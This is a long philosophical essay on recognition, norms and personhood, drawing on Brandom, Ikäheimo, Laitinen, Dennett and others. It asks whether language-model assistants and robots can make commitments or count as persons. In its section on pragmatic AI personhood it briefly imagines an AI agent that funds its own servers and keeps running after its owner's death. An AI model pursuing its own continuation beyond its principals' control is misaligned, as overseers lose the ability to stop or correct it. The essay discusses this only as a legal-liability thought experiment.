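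Norms arise when one creature responds to another's desire. For example, Ann sees Ben eat some red berries and stop, satisfied. His success disposes her to eat such berries when she is hungry. She treats Ben's hunger as a standard that his eating met, though she does not feel it. Brandom calls this simple recognition and says that it acknowledges Ben's authority about what is food.

Authority may not be the right word. Ann could learn the same thing from watching a bird, or from a laboratory report, without treating either as an authority. The model also assumes that the two have similar needs. A farmer who watches a cow eat grass knows that grass is food for the cow but is not inclined to eat it. Brandom offers his account only for the most basic case, and it needs an addition to explain how anyone recognises a creature with a different kind of life.

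Still, Brandom says explicitly that a being can receive simple recognition without being able to recognise anyone. A newborn or a dog can therefore be recognised in this thin sense, as a being for whom things are good or bad to eat.

Mutuality enters at the next level, which Brandom calls robust recognition. Ann takes Ben to be someone who recognises others, and this means accepting the authority of his recognitions, so she must recognise whomever he recognises. Brandom needs no third level, since recognising someone as a robust recogniser would add nothing to the commitments Ann already has through robust recognition.

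His structural argument follows. Write *x* R *y* for "*x* robustly recognises *y*".

1. R is transitive: if *x* R *y* and *y* R *z*, then *x* R *z*. Brandom holds that this belongs to the nature of robust recognition.
2. R is symmetric in a community of mutual recognition: if *x* R *y*, then *y* R *x*.
3. Ann R Ben, so by step 2, Ben R Ann.
4. Apply step 1 with Ann as both *x* and *z*. Since Ann R Ben and Ben R Ann, it follows that Ann R Ann.

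If Ann accepts Ben's judgement about who counts as a judge, and Ben counts Ann, then Ann has to count herself. For Brandom, to be self-conscious is to apply to yourself, as Ann does here, the idea of a self that you first applied to someone else. The proof requires Ann to recognise at least one person, as Brandom admits in a note, so it doesn't apply to someone who recognises nobody.

Suppose that Ann recognises Ben, but he does not recognise her. She is still committed to recognising everyone on Ben's list, but she is not on it, so we cannot reach step 4. A third person can sometimes fix this. If Ben recognises Cal and Cal recognises Ann, transitivity commits Ben to recognising Ann.

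If recognition is one-sided, the proof that Ann recognises herself fails, but she may still recognise herself. Brandom set out to explain why mutual recognition is *necessary* for self-recognition, and he concludes that robust self-consciousness is achievable only through it. The algebra shows only that mutual recognition is *sufficient*. The formal argument allows recognition to work like the relation "at least as tall as". That relation is transitive, and everyone is at least as tall as himself, but it is not symmetric, since a mother is at least as tall as her toddler and the toddler is not as tall as her.

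Brandom's further premise is that a creature can get the idea of a self only by recognising others, because theirs are the first desires that it attributes without feeling them. This explains why Ann needs someone to recognise, but not why she needs him to recognise her back. Even if Ben ignores her completely, she might notice that she does the same things with berries as he does.

Russon makes the opposite objection. He accepts that Brandom has found many of the necessary conditions for ascribing agency to one another, but thinks they are insufficient because agency involves a dimension of freedom that recognition between people cannot capture. If both objections are right, mutual recognition is one good way to come to see oneself as a subject of norms, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

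### Whether recognition is transitive

The first step of the proof is also open to doubt. Suppose Ann respects the judgement of Ben, a mountain guide, and Ben respects Cal's judgement about avalanches. But Ann has twice seen Cal misread a slope. It would be strange to tell her that she must either defer to Cal or stop respecting Ben.

Brandom can agree, because he describes this authority as provisional and defeasible. Ben's opinion gives Ann a reason to trust Cal, but what she saw outweighs it. But then step 4 is defeasible too. A woman might come out of a humiliating marriage convinced that her judgement is worthless. She respects her friend's judgement and knows that her friend respects hers, but she thinks her friend is mistaken on this one point. Brandom's argument gives her a reason to recognise herself, but she believes she has stronger reasons not to.

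But her position is less stable than Ann's on Cal, because if her judgement really is worthless, so is her judgement that her friend is mistaken. Transitivity therefore seems more secure in the case Brandom needs, where the chain leads back to the person who started it, than in general.

A second difficulty is whether transitivity describes whom people actually recognise or whom they are committed to recognising. Many people respect a colleague but refuse to respect those whom the colleague respects. Brandom need not treat them as counterexamples, because he claims that they are *committed* to recognising these others, and people often fail to live up to their commitments. But on this reading, the proof shows that Ann is committed to recognising herself, not that she does, and self-consciousness seems to be a state she is in rather than a commitment.

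### Whether norms come first

On the main rival view, norms, reasons and values exist before recognition, which responds to them. Ikäheimo, in *Primary Recognition and Secondary Recognition*, attributes to Honneth and Laitinen a version in which recognition responds to valuable features that exist at least partly independently of it. He also finds the view in Mattias Iser's proposal that critics of society need a concept of *justified* recognition, since something other than the recognition has to justify it. Laitinen's idea of adequate regard seems to require the view too, because regard can be adequate only if there is something it ought to fit.

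Ikäheimo defends the Hegelian order, in which recognition comes before norms, practical reasons and intrinsic values. He argues that it must come first because mere animals have none of these and recognition is what makes them persons. His argument is strong for social norms. A rule such as "no parking here on market days" exists only as long as people acknowledge it. Fear may sustain it for a while, but once nobody thinks that drivers *ought* to comply, only coercion remains, which is not a norm by itself.

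He needs a different argument for values, because it is less obvious that a child's happiness would stop mattering if people stopped caring about it. He asks what reason anyone could give for valuing a person for her own sake. Her usefulness to others is the wrong kind of reason. He thinks that calling her valuable for her own sake only expresses the attitude that was supposed to be justified. He concludes that love has causes but no reasons, and that intrinsic value appears only to those who love. A newborn's vulnerability, for example, moves her parents to love her but doesn't give them a reason to.

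Laitinen's side has a good answer to this. A father who gets up at night to feed his daughter can explain that she was hungry. Her hunger seems to be a reason for him to get up whether or not he feels moved, and he can cite it without claiming that she is useful or merely asserting that she has value. Ikäheimo could reply that her hunger is a reason only for those who already care. But then a father who does not care has no reason to feed his daughter, which is hard to believe.

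The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that elementary recognition may be a source of norms, but that people never create their reasons from scratch, because they grow up with meanings that others have maintained. Norms therefore precede recognition for any particular child, but whether they did so for humanity as a whole remains in dispute.

Brandom sees two dangers, which he calls fetishism and alienation. Fetishism is mistaking the products of one's own activity for objective features of the world, as members of a caste society may take rank to be a fact of nature. Alienation occurs when people who have recognised this mistake can no longer treat any norm as binding. Laitinen is open to the charge of fetishism, and Brandom has to show that his own theory does not lead to alienation.

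The difference matters most when a community recognises the wrong things. If the men in a community accept one another's testimony but give women's no weight, then on Laitinen's view they are mistaken, because they fail to respond to the women's competence as witnesses, which exists whether or not anyone recognises it. He must then explain how people could discover a value that nobody around them acknowledges.

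Brandom can criticise the valley from the inside. The men are in the master's position because they rely on the women's deference as proof of their own authority while denying that women's judgements count.

Suppose all the competent adults in a town recognise one another fully and agree that children with profound cognitive disabilities have no claim on anyone. This time there is no one-sided deference to expose, because the children defer to nobody and no adult's authority depends on theirs. Mutual recognition in the town is as complete as it could be, yet what the adults agree about the children is terrible.

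A follower of Brandom would look for an inconsistency in the townspeople's views. If they think that a man keeps his claims after a severe stroke, for example, they have accepted a principle that also covers the children, perhaps without noticing. This criticism will work in many towns, but it depends on what the people there accept, and it would not apply to a town that also abandoned its stroke patients. Laitinen can say that this second town is even worse than the first.

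It seems best to say that recognition creates statuses such as being promised something or holding an office, while some reasons, such as a child's pain, exist whether or not anyone acknowledges them. Even on Brandom's view, a norm can protect beings who don't help uphold it, as when people make and enforce a rule against beating dogs.

### An artificial speaker that gives reasons

Brandom's thesis is strongest for statuses such as making a claim. He describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which each player keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to and whether they are entitled to it.

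Priya is using her local council's assistant for tenants, which is built on a language model. It tells her that her landlord must return her deposit within ten days. She moved out three weeks ago, so she adds to her score of the assistant's commitments that the money is overdue. She asks for a reason, and it cites a clause, which gives it some entitlement to its claim. When she points out that the clause covers only furnished flats and that hers was unfurnished, it withdraws the claim. She then removes the claim from the score, along with everything that depended on it.

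Keeping this score helps Priya work out what she can rely on, whatever the assistant is. But she could do the same with a guidebook by checking page 40 against page 10. In this weak sense, a commitment is just what follows from the words. In the full sense, a speaker who makes a commitment is answerable for it, and others may demand that the speaker defend it, take it back or repair any harm it caused.

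It is less clear whether the assistant keeps score on Priya. It may remark that she earlier gave a different moving date, so it tracks what she has said. If holding someone to a commitment means only noticing the clash and asking about it, the assistant holds Priya to her commitments. If it also means treating her as answerable, as a friend does who stops trusting a liar, the assistant may not hold anyone to a commitment. Priya would then be treating the assistant as a participant without being treated as one herself. Brandom's proof would fail, as it did for Ann when Ben ignored her, and Priya could not gain self-recognition through the assistant.

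In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that all exchanges with language models are one-sided, because only humans enforce standards of correctness and bear accountability, and an output has no standing until a human takes it up. In his view, this holds however capable the model is, because undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements, and benchmarks cannot detect such a position. He says the same of conventions that emerge among interacting models, which he considers only stable patterns until people assess them.

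Of the three conditions, accountability carries the most weight because it separates machines from people. Dependence on uptake does not, since a person's letter also has no standing in a conversation if nobody opens it. Fenoglio leaves open whether artificial systems could satisfy his criterion within future institutions, which is in some tension with his statement that the asymmetry is not a contingent feature of current technology.

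Suppose the council published the assistant's errors and barred it from advising on deposits after three of them. The assistant would then face challenges and sanctions and could lose an entitlement. Fenoglio could still object that assessment has to be reciprocal, so the assistant would have to judge others too, and that a sanction must deprive its recipient of something. The second objection is harder to settle, because a barred solicitor loses her income and reputation, but it is not obvious that the assistant loses anything.

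Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing following a rule from merely conforming to it. Children learn to speak among people who treat them as answerable for what they say. He argues that language models instead learn statistical patterns of words, and that later training on human feedback does not change this. In his view, their outputs only simulate assertion. He proposes calling these outputs degenerate speech acts, because they have the form of a claim but no one undertakes the commitment that a claim involves.

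He rejects the idea that models make "proto-assertions", as small children do while they are still learning, because he thinks models respond to a different kind of norm altogether. He may be rejecting it too quickly. Adults treat a two-year-old as answerable well before she is, and on a recognition theory this treatment helps to make her answerable. He needs to explain why the same treatment could never help to make a machine answerable. Also, how a system was trained does not by itself settle what it has come to respond to.

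Sambrotta also rejects the idea that a chatbot asserts things by proxy, since in ordinary use no identifiable party takes responsibility for what it says. Priya's assistant is an exception because the council provides it to give advice, and she can complain to the council if a wrong answer loses her money. The council therefore probably fits the role of speaker better than the assistant does.

The case for language models is strongest on meaning. According to *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), models trained only on text may fit what Brandom calls hyper-inferentialism, the view that inferences between sentences are enough to give words their content. Brandom's own view also counts the links between words and perception and action, and according to the paper, models that also process images could fit that view. Sambrotta mentions a proposal from Simonelli's *Sapience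 without Sentience* (2026) that conceptual understanding might exist without conscious awareness. If so, lack of experience would not exclude a machine from the game of giving and asking for reasons. But someone can accept both points and still deny that a model is answerable for what it says, so neither point gives it the standing that Fenoglio and Sambrotta deny it.

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) put this question to a model directly by treating one short answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, as a set of commitments. He then pushed the model towards morally loaded vocabulary and stipulated a finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. Claude stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but Muhammad judged that it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing claims.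 One answer from one model is little evidence, and people also evade this responsibility. The test is still the right kind, because it examines what a speaker does with a claim after losing the entitlement to it.

Others think the question has no single answer. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, says the answer depends on which theory of meaning one applies. Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"* reports a compromise from the philosopher Pete Wolfendale, stated in the title. This compromise fits Priya's assistant fairly well. The assistant's claims change what she is entitled to believe, so they are more than noise, but she can't hold it to them as she could hold a housing officer to theirs.

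One-sided scorekeeping also creates a practical problem. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's terms to analyse overclaiming, in which speakers assert things more strongly than they are entitled to. Readers then build on the claim, and the error spreads through inferences the speaker will never have to answer for. A housing officer who says "certainly" too often learns to say "probably", because people come back and complain. When a speaker faces no such pressure, the listener has to do all the checking.

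### Rigid and loose practices

Giving reasons is only one social practice, and most practices leave more room for improvisation. *Robot Rulez!?* places practices on a range from maximally rigid to maximally loose, as an alternative to the idea that taking part in a practice means following its rules. Checking tickets at a barrier is near the rigid end, while children's make-believe is near the loose end because the players change what counts as a move as they play. For example, a stick that was a sword becomes a fishing rod as soon as the other players go along with it.

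Loose practices are a technical challenge for robots, and the paper argues that they also raise two normative problems. The first is that robots may make these practices too rigid. If a robot at a care home understands only a few forms of greeting, residents may drop the teasing and private jokes and use only the greetings it understands. The practice of greeting would then become narrower even though nobody had forbidden the jokes.

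The second problem arises if the robot can improvise, and so avoids the threat to the practice posed by a robot that can't. If the residents accept its creative changes as they would accept one another's, it has a claim on them. They would have to recognise it as a co-author of the practice, or perhaps even as a person. Recognising it as a co-author comes close to respect in Ikäheimo's sense.

There may be a position between these two. When a dog runs off with the ball, a game of fetch turns into chase, and the family may keep playing it that way. The dog changed the practice, but the family decided to keep the change, and they need not think the dog had any say in the rules. People could adopt a robot's accidental or even inventive moves in the same way. The robot would be a co-author if its objections counted too, so that when someone broke the new rule and the robot protested, the others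 owed it an answer.

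## Whether personhood is a capacity or a status given by others

A speaker who is owed an answer whenever it objects already has much of what people mean by personhood. Philosophers disagree about where this standing comes from. Many hold that a being is a person because of what it can do, such as reason, plan and take responsibility, whatever anyone thinks of it. Others hold that it is a person at least partly because people take it to be one. *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood* (Laitinen, 2007) calls the capacity view monadic and the relational view dyadic. "Sister" is dyadic because nobody is a sister without being somebody's sister, and the question is whether "person" works the same way.

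### Dennett's six conditions

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett combined the two views in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976). He began by separating persons from human beings, since he thought that nobody's dignity depends on having human parents, or on having been born at all. He also distinguished a metaphysical notion of a person, roughly an intelligent and conscious agent, from the moral notion of someone who is accountable and has rights. He then listed six familiar claims, each of which he thought gave a necessary condition of personhood on some interpretation:

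1. A person is rational.
2. Others can ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to it.
3. Whether it counts as a person depends in some way on the stance that others take towards it.
4. It can return that stance in some way.
5. It can communicate in language.
6. It is conscious in a special way, which philosophers usually call self-consciousness.

Rationality, mental states and the stance of others depend on one another, and Dennett uses them together to define an intentional system, which is anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Even a simple chess program is an intentional system. Its opponent predicts its next move by assuming that it wants to win and will choose a sensible way to do so. This works only as long as the program plays rationally.

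The fourth condition, which excludes the chess program, is that a being must return the stance by crediting others with beliefs and desires of their own. Dennett borrows an example from a man whose dog wanted the armchair he was sitting in. When whining failed, she scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She met the condition if she wanted him to *believe* that she wanted to go out, because that is a desire about his beliefs. She did not meet it if she had only learned that scratching makes him stand up, a simpler explanation that Dennett admits is possible.

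Communication and self-consciousness build on this ability, and David C. Wilson, a commentator on Dennett, describes them as involving further levels of intention. Someone who warns you that a bridge is closed wants you to believe it and also to recognise that she wants you to believe it. A self-conscious being has desires about its own desires, like a smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes. Dennett puts communication before self-consciousness because he thinks people first learn to reason with others and then reason with themselves in the same way.

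Returning the stance demands less than mutual recognition because it doesn't require granting the other party any standing. If the dog really deceived her owner, she used her understanding of his mind to get his seat. A card sharp also uses his understanding of his victims' minds against them. The condition is therefore easier for a machine to meet than mutual recognition would be. A language-model agent that corrects a user's false impression of what it has done behaves as if it had a belief about what the user believes. On Dennett's approach, the main question is whether crediting the agent with such beliefs helps to explain what it does.

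The condition is still too demanding for many human beings. Young, in *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood*, argues that Dennett's concept of a person may be too broad in one sense and too narrow in another. Two cases illustrate the narrowness. Ida is three weeks old and healthy. Nora is thirty. She loves music and turns towards her brother's voice, but because of brain damage she has never understood that other people have thoughts, and she never will. Neither Ida nor Nora can take towards others the stance that others take towards them.

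Dennett accepts this kind of result. He remarks that people already deny infants and people with severe mental disabilities at least some crucial elements of personhood. He also says that the moral notion of a person is an ideal that human beings meet only approximately, and that any threshold for counting as a person would be arbitrary. That is a good reason not to let anything important depend on the threshold, but it leaves open what others owe to Nora.

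### Capacities, standing and legal status

Part of the difficulty is that "person" means several things at once. In his later book on the human life-form, Ikäheimo uses the word for psychological, intersubjective and institutional features. The psychological features are capacities, the intersubjective ones consist in how other people regard someone, and the institutional ones include the rights and duties that the law assigns to her. In his earlier article on recognition as a vital need, Ikäheimo divides capacities and interpersonal standing along three dimensions:

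| Dimension | Capacity | Standing with others |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic (norms) | She can help to make and uphold norms | Others respect her as a co-authority |
| Axiological (values) | She can care about someone's good for its own sake | Others care about her good for its own sake |
| Cooperative | She can contribute freely and for another's sake | Others are grateful to her |

Ikäheimo replaces what Honneth calls esteem with gratitude. A master can value a slave's strength as he values a good plough, so Ikäheimo thinks valuing someone's usefulness does not amount to treating them as a person. We feel genuine gratitude only towards someone who helped us freely and for our own sake.

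Capacities, standing and legal status do not always go together. A slave may have every capacity in the table but no legal rights, and his master gives him no say, love or thanks. His fellow slaves may still respect and love him, so he has a standing with them that he lacks with his master. A homeless man may have a passport and a vote while the people who pass him every day treat him as an obstacle on the pavement. Ikäheimo says that someone can have legal rights and still be desperately excluded from personhood in this everyday sense.

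Ida is in almost the opposite position. The law gives her rights and her parents love her, but she has hardly any of the capacities. Even her standing is uneven, because nobody treats her as a co-authority, and her parents are grateful *for* her rather than *to* her. On the formula for recognition that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Ikäheimo, being loved would depend on judging those who love you to be competent judges. Ida's case shows that it cannot, because she considers nobody a competent judge, yet her parents' care for her own sake matters a great deal to her life.

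In *Recognition and Social Ontology*, Ikäheimo and Laitinen discuss offices, which exist only through recognition, and distinguish granting someone a power from responding to a power she already has. The state grants a police officer the right to arrest people, and a suspect who comes along quietly responds to that right. If personhood were like the office of police officer, someone would have had to grant it.

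### Whether recognition finds persons or makes them

Laitinen (2002) argues in *Interpersonal recognition* that recognition is both a response to value and a precondition of personhood. If it is a precondition, it is again hard to say whom one wrongs by withholding it. If it is only a response, the one recognized seems to be a person already, so recognition can't help make them one.

His later article works this out with a few letters. Let C stand for having enough of the relevant capacities, N for the moral status that obliges others to treat one properly, R for being recognised, and P for full personhood. Laitinen attributes to Dennett the view that capacities and recognition together make a person and that moral status belongs to persons:

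(C + R = P) → N

Now imagine a society that consistently refuses to recognise the members of one ethnic group. They have C but lack R, so they are not persons in this sense, and N never arises. The racists would then be wronging nobody, and the more consistently they refused recognition, the safer they would be from criticism. Laitinen calls this the moral objection and avoids it by changing the order:

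C → N → R

On one account, capacities alone ground the moral requirements, and recognition means responding to them adequately. Full personhood on this account includes capacities, moral requirements and recognition (C + N + R = P). People whom nobody recognises are not fully actual persons, but others still owe them recognition.

Laitinen's objection may be unfair to Dennett, who defines an intentional system by whether people *can* explain its behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. A racist may refuse to explain his neighbours' behaviour this way, but such explanations would work if he tried. On this reading, Dennett's third condition doesn't require anyone to actually take the stance, so consistent racism doesn't remove anyone's personhood. But Dennett also wrote that our treating someone as a person is "somehow and to some extent constitutive" of being one, and the objection does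 apply to that statement.

Laitinen's solution protects everyone who has the capacities, but it leaves recognition with little role in constituting personhood. If everyone around a woman treats her as a tool, then on his view she still has every basic claim that a person has, but she is not a fully actual person. He can say that full actuality as a person is what the others deprive her of. It seems clearer to say that she is a person whom others fail to treat as one. The standing that makes it wrong to use her as a tool would then not consist, even partly, in recognition.

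It is harder to explain how anyone comes to have the capacities, since human beings develop them only through others' recognition. Laitinen answers that Ida's potential gives other people reasons not to harm her and to do their share in bringing her up. By responding to those reasons, they recognise her as a potential person and so help her acquire the capacities, which then ground the requirements that adults are under towards one another. He notes that potential does not confer everything that actual capacity does, just as a prince does not yet have the rights of a king. For example, Ida may have a strong claim to attention but no claim to a vote.

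### The child and the loyal domestic animal

More than two centuries earlier, Fichte had asked how to draw the boundary. In a passage that Seelmann and Zabel's volume quotes in German, he wonders how he can know which objects are rational beings. He asks whether the protection of the law belongs only to the white European or also to the black African, only to the adult or also to the child, and whether it might also belong to the loyal domestic animal.

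Fichte replies that nature settled this question long ago. Nobody who sees a human being for the first time flees as if from a predator or prepares to kill and eat the person. People immediately expect to communicate. He supports this with an argument about the body. An animal's body is suited to a definite range of movements, but no such range explains what a human body is for, so an observer can make sense of it only through his concept of himself as a free being. The human shape is therefore "necessarily sacred" to human beings, and on this argument the child is included and the dog is not.

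In his chapter of the volume, Ikäheimo argues that the gap between believing that someone is rational and summoning him comes from an ambiguous word. Fichte says that everyone must *regard* (*halten*) every other human being as his equal, which can mean believing something about him or treating him in a certain way. A slave trader who advertises a captive's skill at languages believes that the captive is rational but doesn't treat him as an equal. Ikäheimo prefers Fichte's remark about expecting communication. Because communication requires two participants, he reads the expectation as including a willingness to communicate, which is already a way of treating someone.

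This reading improves the account of the child but makes it harder to exclude the animal, because a shepherd who whistles to his dog also expects an answer and is willing to give one. If the human shape is what counts, a robot like Nadine also qualifies, because it has a human face and hands. Fichte could say that the shape is only evidence of reason and that this evidence is misleading in Nadine's case. But then it is also misleading in Nora's case. On this argument, anyone who learned the facts about her would have no reason to treat her differently from the dog.

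### An infant and a woman who will never reciprocate

Laitinen states the problem raised by cases like Nora's as three claims that cannot all be true: all human beings are entitled to equal respect, moral status depends on having the features that make someone a person, and some human beings lack those features.

Laitinen tries to keep human equality by loosening the link between status and features. Perhaps it is enough to stand in a *suitable relation* to those features. Ida has them potentially, a man with advanced dementia once had them, and Nora belongs to a species whose normal members have them. Laitinen argues that species membership makes some difference, because lacking these capacities is a loss for a human being but not for a frog, which can live a complete frog's life without them. The rule would cover the members of any species whose normal members are persons, so it does not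 simply favour human beings. He leaves open whether such a relation can support equal moral status.

Nora's loss probably cannot by itself give her the same moral status as her brother. It may entitle her to help that a frog does not need, but people who have lost their sight or their savings have also suffered a loss, and nobody thinks their moral status comes from that. The argument also makes her status depend on what other human beings are normally like, which seems a roundabout reason for not hurting her.

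Laitinen discusses a different idea that suits Nora better, although he introduces it for another purpose. On what he calls a buck-passing account, personhood adds nothing to the moral importance of the features that make someone a person. He imagines a community with no word for "person" whose members still respond properly to features such as one another's self-awareness and autonomy. They could notice that Nora feels pain, enjoys music and misses her brother when he is away, and each fact would give them a reason to treat her in some ways and not others. They would not need to decide whether she was a person. A dog would have some of the same claims for the same reasons.

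This does not provide equality, since a being with more of the relevant features would generate more reasons. Laitinen suggests that a norm of equality can exclude some differences from consideration, much as an officer's order gives a soldier a reason to stop weighing the pros and cons for himself. Extra intelligence then makes no difference to the basic respect owed to those above some threshold of capacity. He adds that a community may extend equality to all human beings, but that without a justification this would only be favouritism towards its own species. So there is a fairly secure argument that people owe Nora something for her own sake, and a much less secure one that they owe her exactly what they owe everyone else.

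### Becoming a person in a community

In *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984), the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti describes a tradition in which the community defines someone as a person, rather than any fixed quality of rationality, will or memory. People become persons gradually by passing through rites of incorporation and carrying out their obligations to others, and they can fail to become persons. As evidence, he mentions that communities mourn an elder much more elaborately than a small child, and that English speakers readily call a newborn "it". Personhood can also fade after death. Ancestors remain persons while the living remember them by name, and later become as nameless as a newborn.

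On this view Ida is not yet a person and Nora may never become one. A defender could say that Menkiti is describing a moral achievement, and that people can owe a great deal to someone who has not reached it. But Menkiti also connects rights with a capacity for moral sense, drawing on the American philosopher John Rawls, and he warns against ascribing rights to animals. He allows that the capacity need not be realised, which could support rights for Ida but not for Nora.

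The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye rejects this account in *Person and Community in Akan Thought* (1992). He argues that a human being is a person at any age and in any social position, and that she acquires status, habits and character through her life in the community. He says the restrained mourning among the Akan of Ghana occurs because they believe excessive grief may harm the mother, not because they believe the child was less than a person. He seems right about this evidence, because how people mourn depends on many things besides what they think the dead person was. But Gyekye also holds that persons are naturally social and capable of reason and moral judgement, which brings back the problem of those who lack these capacities.

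In *An African Theory of Moral Status* (2012), Thaddeus Metz keeps the emphasis on relationships but drops the requirement of achievement. For him, moral status depends on a being's *capacity* to take part in communal relationships, in which people share a way of life and care about one another's good. A being can take part as a subject, by identifying with others and caring for them, or as an object, by being identified with and cared for. Beings that can do both have full moral status, and those that can only be objects have partial status. Metz thinks a human with a severe mental disability has a higher status than an animal with the same inner abilities, because people are much better able to include her in such relationships.

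His theory avoids Laitinen's moral objection because it relies on which relationships are possible, not which ones exist. If a town shuns Nora, she can still be an object of its care. But her place above the animal depends on what other people are able to feel. If humans had evolved to bond more easily with dogs than with disabled humans, the ranking would be reversed, even though Nora and the dog would be no different. Metz gives Nora a claim that doesn't require her to reciprocate, but it is not equal to the claim of people who can.

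### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community attaches to something it can identify and hold to account. They propose this in place of asking what persons really are. In their view, an entity is a person when it is appropriate for strangers to regard it as having these rights and responsibilities, and what is appropriate depends on which conduct the community sanctions.

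Leibo and colleagues take the idea from work on property by the political scientists Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, who showed that ownership consists of separable rights. Someone may have a right to use a field but not to sell it. The rights and duties of personhood can be separated in the same way. A community might make an AI agent liable to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it sign contracts without deciding whether it is conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If the agent then caused harm, treating it as a defendant would let a court seize its funds, as courts already seize ships whose owners they cannot reach.

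The paper's example of the opposite arrangement is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which received legal personhood in 2017. According to the paper, Māori legal thought treats the river as an ancestor that has already fulfilled its duty by shaping the lives of the people along it, and Māori guardianship of the river is a reciprocal act. This is reciprocity without mutual recognition, because the river does not have to recognize anyone. Nora's brother might say something similar about her, because she has shaped his life too. But an infant abandoned on the day she is born has not yet given anyone anything, and her claim to be fed does not seem weaker as a result.

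The flexibility of this approach also makes it dangerous. If personhood is a status that a community confers because it is useful, the community can withdraw it from anyone when it stops being useful. Leibo and colleagues write that if people stopped treating some conduct as inappropriate, it would stop being inappropriate. This is close to a view that Laitinen rejects at the start of his argument, that whatever people do determines what is right, so moral requirements are impossible to violate. On the pragmatic view, a town that stopped protecting people like Nora would have changed its norms without making a mistake about her.

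Leibo and colleagues reply that they do not deny the authority of constitutions and human rights law, which they regard as settlements that institutions have enacted. They also point out that established norms are hard for any individual to change, and that belief in a true essence of persons has often failed to protect anybody. They note that Aristotle did not count women or slaves as persons able to share in the moral and political life of the city, and they argue that all sides in such disputes have used absolute metaphysical claims to make their opponents look irrational. This is a fair warning about what such theories can achieve in practice. But the difficulty of abolishing a norm does not show that abolishing it would wrong anyone, and a true claim about whom we may not harm remains true even if it persuades nobody.

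A pragmatist could still criticise the town's new norm for serving people badly, but would then have to say whose interests count in judging what is useful. If Nora's interests count before the town has given her any status, at least one thing about her standing does not come from the town. If they count only afterwards, the town can make its decision look useful by leaving her out of the calculation. The problem does not arise for a ship. If courts stopped allowing suits against ships, creditors might lose money but the ship would not suffer, whereas Nora would be frightened and in pain if the town stopped protecting her.

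## Whether duties can be owed to those who cannot demand them

Nora's fear and pain give the townspeople a reason to go on protecting her. But do they owe this protection to Nora, so that stopping would wrong her, or is it only something they ought to provide? Many philosophers think owing something to a person is connected to her being able to demand it, and Nora will never demand anything.

### Duties to someone and duties about someone

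Michael Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?* (2004), uses an imagined woman called Sylvia to illustrate duties owed to a person. It would be wrong to kill her to move ahead of her on a law school's waiting list, to save five patients with her organs, or to satisfy a tyrant who will otherwise murder several other people. Thompson argues that the killing is ruled out, even when it would do a lot of good, because you have a duty *to* Sylvia and would wrong her by breaking it. He calls such duties bipolar, and other writers call them directed. Sylvia's claim, in Hohfeld's sense, is the same relation seen from her side.

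Some duties are not owed to anyone. Thompson thinks that if you lie to someone who asks you an intrusive question, you have done something wrong and may be ashamed of it, but you have not wronged him.

The law has both forms. In a lawsuit over a broken contract, one person complains about what another did to her, and if she wins, the other must compensate her. In a prosecution, the state complains that someone broke the law. Thompson writes that the victim is involved only as "raw material in respect of which one might do wrong", as rare birds or old buildings could be. So a law against hitting infants doesn't show that anyone owes infants anything, just as a law against demolishing old churches doesn't show that anyone owes churches anything.

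Promises are the standard example of a directed duty. In Jonker's *In Defense of Directed Duties* (2017), someone has promised to help Stephanie move house, so he not only ought to help but owes it to her. Stephen Darwall's *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* explains this difference by what only the promisee can do. She can release him beforehand, and if he fails to turn up, she can forgive him or seek compensation, whereas her neighbour can only think badly of him.

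Three-week-old Ida can do none of this. If being owed a duty consists in having these powers, nobody owes Ida anything. Jonker's supervisor, R. Jay Wallace, has particular reason to resist that result, because in *The Moral Nexus* (2019) he understands moral obligations in general as owed to someone who has a matching claim. On such a view, if nobody could owe Ida anything, nobody would have a moral obligation to feed her, except perhaps one owed to her parents.

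A less obvious obstacle comes from Thompson's own account, in which two parties can stand in this relation only if each could, at least potentially, think of it in the first person. For example, you would think that you owe Sylvia her life, and she would think that you owe it to her. "Potentially" may cover Ida, who will be able to think such things in a few years, but it is hard to see how it could cover Nora.

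### Resenting people and managing them

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson described two attitudes people take towards one another. Under the participant attitude, we respond to the good or ill will others show us with feelings such as gratitude, resentment and forgiveness. Under the objective attitude, we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train.

Excuses show how we move between the two. If a man treads on your hand because somebody pushed him, you stop resenting him for it, but he remains someone you could resent. Other excuses concern the man himself. As The Open University summarises Strawson, some people excused this way are only temporarily not fully responsible, while others, such as a child or an addict, are not fully responsible because of who or how they are. Strawson thinks the objective attitude suits them. You can fight or negotiate with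 someone you see this way, but you can at most pretend to quarrel with him.

The objective attitude need not be cold, since it leaves room for pity and some kinds of love. Tamler Sommers argues in *The Philosophical Quarterly* that the results of adopting it all the time would be far more acceptable than they may appear. Parents mostly mix it with the participant attitude, as when they scold a toddler.

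Strawson's excuses concern whom to blame and leave open who can be wronged. A three-year-old who breaks a vase is exempt from resentment, but if a man breaks her arm, other people resent him on her behalf, and they seem to think that he has wronged *her*. So we can consistently take a largely objective attitude to what a child does and still think that people owe her things. Darwall's theory makes this view harder to hold, because it ties the standing to make demands closely to the ability to answer them.

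### What a demand presupposes

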